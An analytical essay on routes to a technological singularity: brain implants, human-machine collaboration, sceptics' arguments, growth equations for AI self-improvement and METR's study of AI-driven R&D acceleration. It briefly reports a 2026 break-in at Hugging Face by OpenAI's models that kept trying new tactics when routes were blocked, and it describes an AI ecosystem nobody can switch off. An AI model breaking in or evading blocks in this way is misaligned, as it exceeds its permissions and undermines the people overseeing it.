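Moving a cursor requires a different calculation. Researchers commonly ask a participant to select targets from a grid and use this formula:

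bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

Here N is the number of possible targets. On a grid of about 1,000 squares, each correct selection is worth roughly 10 bits. In October 2026 Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second, which would be slightly more than one correct selection per second on such a grid. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on Neuralink's own publications, puts ordinary mouse use by able-bodied people at 8 to 10 bits per second. CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, so their records are not directly comparable.

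Words per minute can also be a misleading measure. Paradromics, a competing implant company, points out that two devices can produce the same words per minute with very different delays. A delay of several seconds matters little when someone is writing a letter, but it makes normal conversation impossible.

These results come from very few people. By 28 January 2026, two years after its first operation, Neuralink had 21 participants and trials in four countries. No health authority had approved its device by the end of October. Synchron, which threads its implant through a blood vessel to avoid open brain surgery, placed it in ten people in its first two trials. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues estimate that implants in blood vessels can transmit only about 1 bit per second (*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, 2025),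 but their paper presents a competing device made by Paradromics. Merge Labs, a start-up co-founded by Sam Altman, is at a much earlier stage. *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) gives its reported valuation as $850 million, which reflects investors' hopes rather than a measured connection speed.

Implants are also becoming easier to use. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software because the signals from their neurons drift. After the company trained its models on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, some participants needed only about 10 minutes a week. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers transferred a model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged. The transferred model performed better than the second participant's existing software. If this works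 widely, each new user will benefit from the experience of earlier ones.

El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes Musk's forecast that implants will far exceed the speed of the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. Progress so far has been much slower than that forecast implies. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* gives 3.7 bits per second as the best result in a 2017 Stanford study, so the best cursor rate roughly tripled in nine years. At that pace, it would take about another seventeen years to reach 100 bits per second, the rate Vinge said in 1993 would be of great use to stroke patients.

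Two results from different laboratories are weak evidence of a trend, and better electrodes could produce a sudden jump. Perkins and colleagues report more than 200 bits per second in preclinical tests. But those tests measured how much information the device could pick up, and a person would still have to produce useful thoughts at that rate. Neuralink's cursor implants read the part of the brain that controls movement, so they mostly carry instructions a healthy person would send through their hands. This is extremely valuable to someone who is paralysed, but it does not yet make anyone more intelligent.

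Vinge saw in 1993 that connecting brains directly to computers would be difficult. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require extraordinarily precise electrode placement. Adding a new pathway would be harder still, because a brain would not be set up to use it. He speculated that the connection might have to be present while the brain was developing, and suggested experiments on animal embryos.

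### Objections

Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route, but he couldn't convince himself of it. He feared a "sinister elite" because evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. A machine built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified person, which reverses the usual view that the machine is the greater danger.

Vinge's best reply is that amplification could happen gradually. A sudden leap by a few people would be dangerous, but slow progress would give others time to copy each advance and would let people understand it before the next one. This reply works better for human-machine teams than for implants, because sharing software is much easier than performing brain surgery on many people. It also depends on many people having access to the best AI, which its developers can decide to withhold.

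His other doubt was that biology "doesn't have legs", meaning that machines can keep improving long after the human body reaches its limits. Vinge offered two reasons for hope. People are here first, so they and their early enhancements can influence what follows. Machines may also never overcome all their weaknesses compared with living things, and would then have reason to keep humans around as an "all-purpose backup". The first reason supports collaboration, at least for a while, but the second gives machines no reason to let people make the decisions.

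A more immediate worry is that people will slow the partnership down. Licklider's diary makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose a person must do a fraction h of the original work and a machine does the rest s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If a person still does the actual thinking, which took 15% of Licklider's time, and a machine does the rest ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 4.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine can't make it more than 6.7 times faster unless the person hands over some of the thinking.

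In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) argues that if buyers value machines for how long they can work without human direction, companies will keep extending that time as long as the cost is reasonable. Takahashi also describes an "ecosystem" in which people and many AI systems depend on one another so heavily that nobody can switch the systems off. This resembles Licklider's fig and wasp, but mutual dependence does not put people in charge, so it might not be collaboration in the sense that matters here.

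The strongest answer is that setting an aim takes far less time than achieving it. An architect can describe a building in a few sentences and let the computer work for days, so a slow connection doesn't have to hold the project back. If the architect's share of the work fell to 1.5%, the maximum speed-up could rise to about 67 times, and the architect would still choose what to build. But checking the result takes much longer than asking for it, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models shows why people can't skip the check. So people can keep up with fast machines only if checking gets faster too, perhaps with the help of other AI systems they have reason to trust.

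Licklider conceded that machines might eventually dominate thinking, and guessed that the period of symbiosis between people and machines could last from 10 to 500 years. Eden treats artificial and human superintelligence as competitors in a race. For both writers, amplified people could help to shape what comes next only if amplification advances far enough before machines can do without them.

### What one should see if this view is right

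The collaboration view predicts that people will keep improving the results of capable machines. To test this, we should compare a human-machine team with the same machine working alone. *Uplift*, which measures how much more people produce with AI than without it, cannot test this because it would also rise if the machine did nearly all the work. Chess gives reason for caution, since human-computer teams had an advantage over programs for some years but lost much of it as the programs improved.

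Whether people and machines advance together also depends on the kind of work people do. In Licklider's symbiosis, people would still supply the goals, hypotheses and standards of judgement as machines took over more of the routine work. If each new model instead took over some of those tasks too and left people with whatever it still couldn't do, the partnership would move towards his humanly extended machine.

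Engelbart's version predicts that people who have learned to work well with an AI system will keep getting better results from it than beginners do, and will use those gains to develop better methods and tools. If beginners soon did just as well, the system might simply have become easier to use. But their catching up would count against Engelbart if experts also stopped doing better than the machine did alone.

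Physical merger needs a stricter test, in which healthy people with implants would have to outperform similar people using the same AI through a screen, keyboard and microphone. Neuralink's trials can't yet provide this evidence because they enrol people with paralysis or speech loss and measure how well an implant restores lost abilities. A cursor-control record above the normal range for a mouse is promising, but a test of merger would have to measure whether implants improve reasoning or decisions.

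To learn how long a partnership will last, researchers would need to repeat these comparisons as AI improves, and on harder problems. If machines caught up with teams in one field after another and people found no new way to contribute, Licklider's period of symbiosis would be coming to an end. If people kept finding harder problems on which teams did better, that period could last much longer.

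## The case that no singularity is coming

In both the dominance and collaboration scenarios, intelligence keeps growing until it far exceeds today's human level. Sceptics doubt that this will bring a singularity, for four separate reasons. Each gain in intelligence may take more resources than the last. Society may absorb AI slowly, however good it becomes. Skill at many tasks may not amount to general intelligence. And people living through steady growth may mistake the present for a turning point.

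### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects diminishing returns can accept that AI will improve itself but deny that the improvement will accelerate.

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil that progress faces a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need. The brain was their main example. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* explains how this complexity led Allen to conclude that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. He argued that such AI needs software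 as well as hardware, and that programmers can get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch.

Developers built today's models without understanding the brain, so that part of the argument is out of date. The argument still applies more broadly, because researchers in any mature field must learn more before they can add to it. A machine that can read the whole literature should be slowed less by this than a person, but it still has to wait for experiments.

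The AI researcher François Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate for the same reason. He rightly rejects patent counts as a measure of progress, since they mostly reflect how many people work in a field. But his claim that progress is linear also requires a unit of progress, and there is no agreed one.

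The technologist Ramez Naam, in a post quoted by Gwern, put numbers on the argument. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. His figure seems to assume that a designer of intelligence 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, yet in his example the team built a mind of intelligence 2. If the formula has to fit that success, it becomes:

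successor's intelligence = √(4 × designer's intelligence)

The AI then builds a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8, which builds one of about 3.4, and later generations approach 4. Naam is still right that no explosion follows, but the AI does improve on itself for a while. The result depends on his assumption that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, every generation would be twice as intelligent as its designer.

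*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) looks for diminishing returns on research spending. If AI were improving itself, each gain should take less human effort and computing power. Instead, annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

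MMLU is a poor test of this because scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 90% can't gain another 16 points, however much it improves. Measures with more room for improvement show much faster progress. Shivam reports figures from the nonprofit METR showing that the length of task AI completes half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026.

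El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling error as evidence that no self-improvement has begun. But El Louadi calculated the curve by putting the growth in computing power into a known scaling law, rather than plotting measured results, so it would look smooth even if models had started to improve themselves.

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that no AI system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in design since 2023. Results from 2026 don't contradict the claim about autonomy, but they suggest that humans are no longer the only ones doing research. Shivam describes an experiment in which Anthropic's AI agents closed 97% of the performance gap on an open-ended safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, though people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

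Some sceptics have adjusted their arguments. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that today's models may be general enough for self-improvement to be starting, but questions the assumptions that lead from there to an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* considers data a likely obstacle.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that would hold even if AI kept improving rapidly. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but gradually. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, divides the process into four stages:

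- **Methods:** researchers develop a new capability, such as large language models.
- **Products:** companies turn it into something useful, such as an AI code editor.
- **Early adoption:** individuals try it out, for example by making simple apps.
- **Adaptation:** organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of it.

A better model speeds up the first stage but does little for the last. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back. For instance, lawyers who can write faster may send each other more documents to work through.

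Deployment, which gives people access to AI, is different from diffusion, in which people change how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day, but use rose sharply once ChatGPT began selecting the model automatically. Some delays therefore come from product design, which a company can fix much faster than a hospital can change its procedures.

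AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against the singularity Ulam described, a sudden break in everyday life. It has less force against Vinge's, because a superhuman mind in a laboratory would meet his definition before most people had used it.

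Narayanan and Kapoor reply that building powerful AI also faces external bottlenecks, which an AI cannot remove by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

### Skill without general intelligence

In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much weaker at common sense and acting in the physical world. Real AGI would have to be good at all cognitive tasks. One test of this is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles Chollet devised to measure how well AI learns unfamiliar skills. On 24 July 2026 the best model scored 30.2% on the latest version, while people generally score close to 100%.

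Marcus judges AI progress by ten tasks he chose with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. In July he thought AI could do at most two. His count may now be too low, because OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 are a strong candidate for the discovery task, even though mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

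Other doubts concern current AI methods. In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hoque cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Hoque also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calling large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. But LeCun has raised $1.03 billion to pursue machine intelligence by another route, so his criticism of language models is weak evidence against the singularity itself.

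Uneven ability is a good reason to deny that AGI has arrived, but a weaker reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, because an AI that writes dreadful screenplays might still be excellent at designing AI. The gaps that affect research matter most. Anthropic itself says its models remain much weaker at choosing their own goals, and Bostrom points out that current systems lack continual learning.

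### Why every moment looks like a turning point

Seth also warns against relying on the feeling that something extraordinary is happening now. If ability doubles every year, then at any date it is about a thousand times greater than it was ten years earlier, and it will grow about a thousandfold again over the next ten. The curve therefore looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it. Kevin Kelly made a similar point on his website The Technium, writing that the take-off of an exponential curve always seems to be "just about now".

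In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told Kelly that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, and not infinite growth. This does not fully answer Kelly's objection. If people can foresee developments only until ability is a thousand times greater than it is now, and ability doubles every year, the horizon is always about ten years away and they never reach it.

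Kurzweil's better answer is that the rate of exponential growth is itself increasing. If so, the doubling time would keep shrinking, and the present really would differ from the past. Seth's argument does not rule this out, but it does mean that anyone who claims to see a turning point needs measurements of the growth rate, not just an impression of speed.

### The dispute of summer 2026

Musk declared on 22 July 2026 that "We are in the Singularity". According to 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), a Chinese news report, he was responding to a list of recent events that included the break-in at Hugging Face, several mathematical results and a large number of software vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's AI. Altman made his own declaration three days later. He had explained his view the year before in *The Gentle Singularity*, which describes a gradual process in which "wonders become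 routine".

The replies to the executives used other definitions of the singularity. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, interviewed by Fortune for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), asked whether AI set its own goals. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the executives were talking nonsense to maintain the hype.

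| Person | Position | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | It has arrived | No stated definition |
| Altman | It is under way | Gradual change as AI's achievements become routine |
| Marcus | Unlikely this decade | Mainly Good's machine, far beyond any person |
| Jackson | Not yet | Loss of control to AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself |
| Crowcroft | No sign of it | Superintelligence; he thinks AI that mainly improves itself is "slowly arriving" |
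| Seth | Recognisable only in hindsight | A critical point in AI's growth |

Altman and Marcus contradict each other less than they seem to, because a gradual transformation could be under way before any machine far surpasses every human. Altman agrees with Seth that no single moment looks like a tipping point. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that Altman believes the classical threshold has been crossed, since Altman expects AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

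Crowcroft blamed the break-in on poor isolation of the test system and dismissed the attack as the kind of tedious automation that amateur hackers use. He has a good case about the isolation, but Hugging Face's investigation found about 17,600 separate actions over several days, with new tactics whenever a route was blocked, which goes well beyond running a fixed script.

The claims may not be only marketing. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving to found a company that aims eventually to automate AI research. This suggests that they believe it is possible, although they now also have a commercial interest in saying so.

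### Vinge's signs of a failed singularity

In 1993, Vinge wrote that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate hardware design. He thought this might happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could have left the computers of the time ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this might look like a golden age, even though progress would have ended.

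Vinge already had collapsed projects at the FBI and in air traffic control as examples of the software failure he described in 2007. He called a future of such failures the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined three ways it might continue: nuclear war, a long and peaceful golden age, or repeated catastrophes and recoveries. He thought the last was the most likely.

The general stall that Vinge described did not happen in the early 2000s, and AI has since taken over some design work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists examples from 2016 onwards, including better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. These are software improvements and Vinge was writing about hardware, but they count against his broader worry that design would resist automation. The stall could still come later if the remaining work proved much harder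 to automate.

### What the sceptics predict

If returns are diminishing, progress should depend on rising budgets and slow soon after companies stop increasing them. The relevant measure is how much money, computing power and human effort each equal gain requires on a test with no maximum score. If the amounts required kept falling while people did less of the research, this argument would be much weaker.

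Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change society slowly, however the models progress. In 2025 they said that the world would look much the same in 2027. They also told readers not to treat the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as evidence for their view, or a future breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means that benchmark scores can't show whether they are right. Two of their other predictions are easier to check. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

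Those who doubt that AI is general should expect each new model to do much worse on unfamiliar problems than on the kinds its developers trained it for. Consistently strong first attempts at many unrelated tests would refute them. High scores on an old version of ARC-AGI would not be enough if the best models again did poorly on the next version.

Seth's argument includes no forecast, but ordinary exponential growth implies a constant doubling time. In Vinge's failed-singularity scenario, that time would eventually lengthen as people ran out of design work they could hand to machines. A few slow months could have many causes, so distinguishing a plateau from a temporary pause would take years of data.

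## When self-improvement runs away and when it fades

People who expect an intelligence explosion and those who expect diminishing returns can use the same equation for AI progress and disagree about only one number in it, which measures how strongly today's ability speeds up the next improvement.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let A stand for the ability of the best AI systems and t for time in years. The equation is:

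dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which ability grows, k sets the pace at the start, and r is the *growth exponent*. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r is below 1, doubling ability less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling ability more than doubles the speed, and A becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call that date a singularity, a much narrower meaning than Vinge's, which requires superhuman minds but not infinite ability.

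Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, the value at which ability doubles every year when r is 1.

| Growth exponent r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.8 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | Grows for ever, by a shrinking percentage |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Doubles every year |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | About 1,100 | Infinite at about 2.9 years |

The date when ability becomes infinite is 1 ÷ ((r − 1) × k), or 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.693) in the last row. After one year the three curves are still so close that a rough measure of ability could easily fail to distinguish them. The first row also shows that ability keeps growing even when self-improvement fades.

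The exponent also depends on the scale. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of chess ratings in his August 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown exponentially. Switching to a logarithmic scale can therefore change r from 1 to 0. It can't remove a true singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

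### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The return to adding researchers, λ, is normally at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a continuing rise in the number of researchers.

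AI could supply the researchers itself. Suppose it does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. A company with a fixed amount of computing power C can then run C × A researchers. Putting that in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth runs away only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it. This model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, whose intelligence stays fixed. Ord thinks it may be a lower bound because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

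*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the same contest with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. Ideas get harder to find, so each later doubling takes more papers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the second takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the first two doublings last 2 and 1.5 months, later ones are shorter still, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

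Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, but for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. In Jones's symbols this *return ratio* is λ ÷ β. The translation is:

growth exponent = 1 + β × (return ratio − 1)

The return ratio and the growth exponent equal 1 at the same point, so either one can be used to tell whether growth runs away. They can differ a good deal elsewhere. If λ is 1, a return ratio of 0.7 means a growth exponent of about 0.57, and a return ratio of 3 means one of about 1.67.

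Progress could be fast even if the sceptics are right that the ratio is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling of software took a month and the ratio were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The equation with A^r leaves nothing between exponential growth and an infinite date. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of formula. His main counterexample is:

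dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. In the long run, A grows far faster than any exponential, but it stays finite on every date. Such growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others' discoveries accumulated. Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that slightly stronger diminishing returns would prevent this kind of growth.

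His second result is more important in practice. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. The time this takes is the *generation time*. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so ability can't become infinite by then.

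A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero, and quickly. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computer chips and then run on the faster chips, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first round takes a year, the rounds last:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

If the first round of self-improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Even if each round added only one unit of ability, ability would become infinite at the end of the second year. But the tenth round would have to take about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute, whereas training a leading model can now take three months.

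Self-improvement reaches a singularity only if the rounds add up to a finite time and the total gain is unlimited. If the rounds took a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, and so on, they would shrink towards zero, but the first hundred would take just over five years and the total would keep growing without limit. If each round took half as long as the last but also gained half as much, an AI that started at 1 and gained 1 in the first round would never get past 3.

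Eth and Davidson considered the training problem before Ord and were less worried about it. A company that made training 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to cut the next run to a third of the length and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective computing power. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. They acknowledge that gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models. Their argument makes much shorter rounds plausible, but Ord argues that rounds will reach a minimum length at some point.

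If they do, Ord expects growth to speed up while machines replace people in the loop, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. That would count against a mathematical singularity but not against Vinge's. Even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would fit ten years of progress into each year.

These results also limit what an indicator can show. Monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% and then 30% does not prove that a singularity is coming, because that pattern can continue forever without one. Whether one occurs depends on how the whole curve behaves, and no finite stretch of data can settle that. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much further the length of each round has to fall.

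### Whether the returns are high enough

Researchers can estimate the return ratio before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch measured improvement by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, and effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson rely on this work. Chan and colleagues report similar estimates for three areas of AI research from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The newest figures are from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

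| Source | What the ratio covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, in Eth and Davidson | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software with hardware held fixed | None given | About 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across the three |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI researchers | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Tadepalli | Share of research tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

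Every central estimate is above 1, but every range includes values below 1. Estimates for older branches of computing vary even more, from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give a growth exponent of 1.39. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about a year and a half.

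However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which Jones's equation normally rules out. The most likely explanation is that something else was helping them. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β would put the exponent at 0.99, just low enough for self-improvement to fade, although a proper new estimate would change β too. Most studies also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements made after a model's main training.

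Tadepalli questions the assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, AI improves by doing more kinds of research task and by using less computing power for the tasks it already does. Neither is enough for runaway growth on its own, because efficiency gains leave people as the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and wider ability spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Growth runs away only if the returns to both exceed 1, which happened in 49% of simulations. It happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten, so better measurement could change the 49% figure substantially.

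Eth and Davidson had put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI could do all AI research, hardware stayed fixed and people didn't intervene. Their agreement with Tadepalli is weaker evidence than it looks, since both draw on some of the same studies of algorithms.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the loop can already sustain itself. They add up the strength of every path by which better AI leads to further improvement. Growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1, just as it does when r exceeds 1. They roughly estimate that, to reach this threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the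 loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

Most of these estimates assume that research progress depends only on the number of researchers. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a software explosion, by definition, would have to happen without additional computers. If good judgement can replace experiments, a growing AI workforce could keep accelerating progress. Otherwise, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for time on the same computers.

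In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* by measuring how much more computing power per employee the companies used as it became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers and computing power can largely replace each other, and the usual condition for an explosion applies, that r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, scarce computing power limits what any number of researchers can do, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

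Their first model gave 2.58, well within the explosive range. The second assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, and gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to choose between them. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The favourable result of 2.58 is also less secure than it looks, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they priced computing power differently.

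The disagreement is about whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop unpromising experiments early. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but this doesn't help if experiments must keep up with the largest models, because those models grow by the same factor. Extrapolating from experiments a thousand times smaller isn't enough either if that ratio stays fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. A direct test would be to give researchers less computing power and measure how much their progress slows.

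### Why every model fails before infinity

No computer can complete infinitely many calculations, so an equation that predicts infinite ability by some date must become inaccurate before then. Eth and Davidson note that signals take time to cross a chip and that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. Chan and colleagues add that some problems must be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are. They also point out that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue.

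Some measures could become infinite without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes. Similarly, the length of task an AI can complete could in principle rise without limit while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Sceptics are therefore right that any explosion must end, but we can infer little from this about how far it would go first. Ord lists several limits that might stop it, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available data. Eth and Davidson expect plenty of room above human level, partly because developers already train leading models with perhaps a hundred times as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years. If machines could learn as efficiently as people, the same hardware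 would produce much more capable models.

The height of the ceiling would have little effect on when the explosion ends. In the worked example with r at 1.5, a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting ability would end it after about 2.8 years, and a ceiling of a million times would end it about a month later.

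## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Good's intelligence explosion could begin only if AI helped to design better AI. Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence of this came from AI companies. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase.

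### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, figures on staff and computing power, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

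To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average of benchmark scores would not work, because models soon reach 100% on easy tests and developers don't run every model on every test. Epoch instead assumes that each model has an ability and each test a difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results. In simplified form:

odds of success = e^(a × (ability − difficulty))

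Here a is how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. As with Elo ratings in chess, a straight line on the index means exponential growth in the odds, and a steeper line means they double faster. Seth's warning about exponential curves is a reason to measure progress this way.

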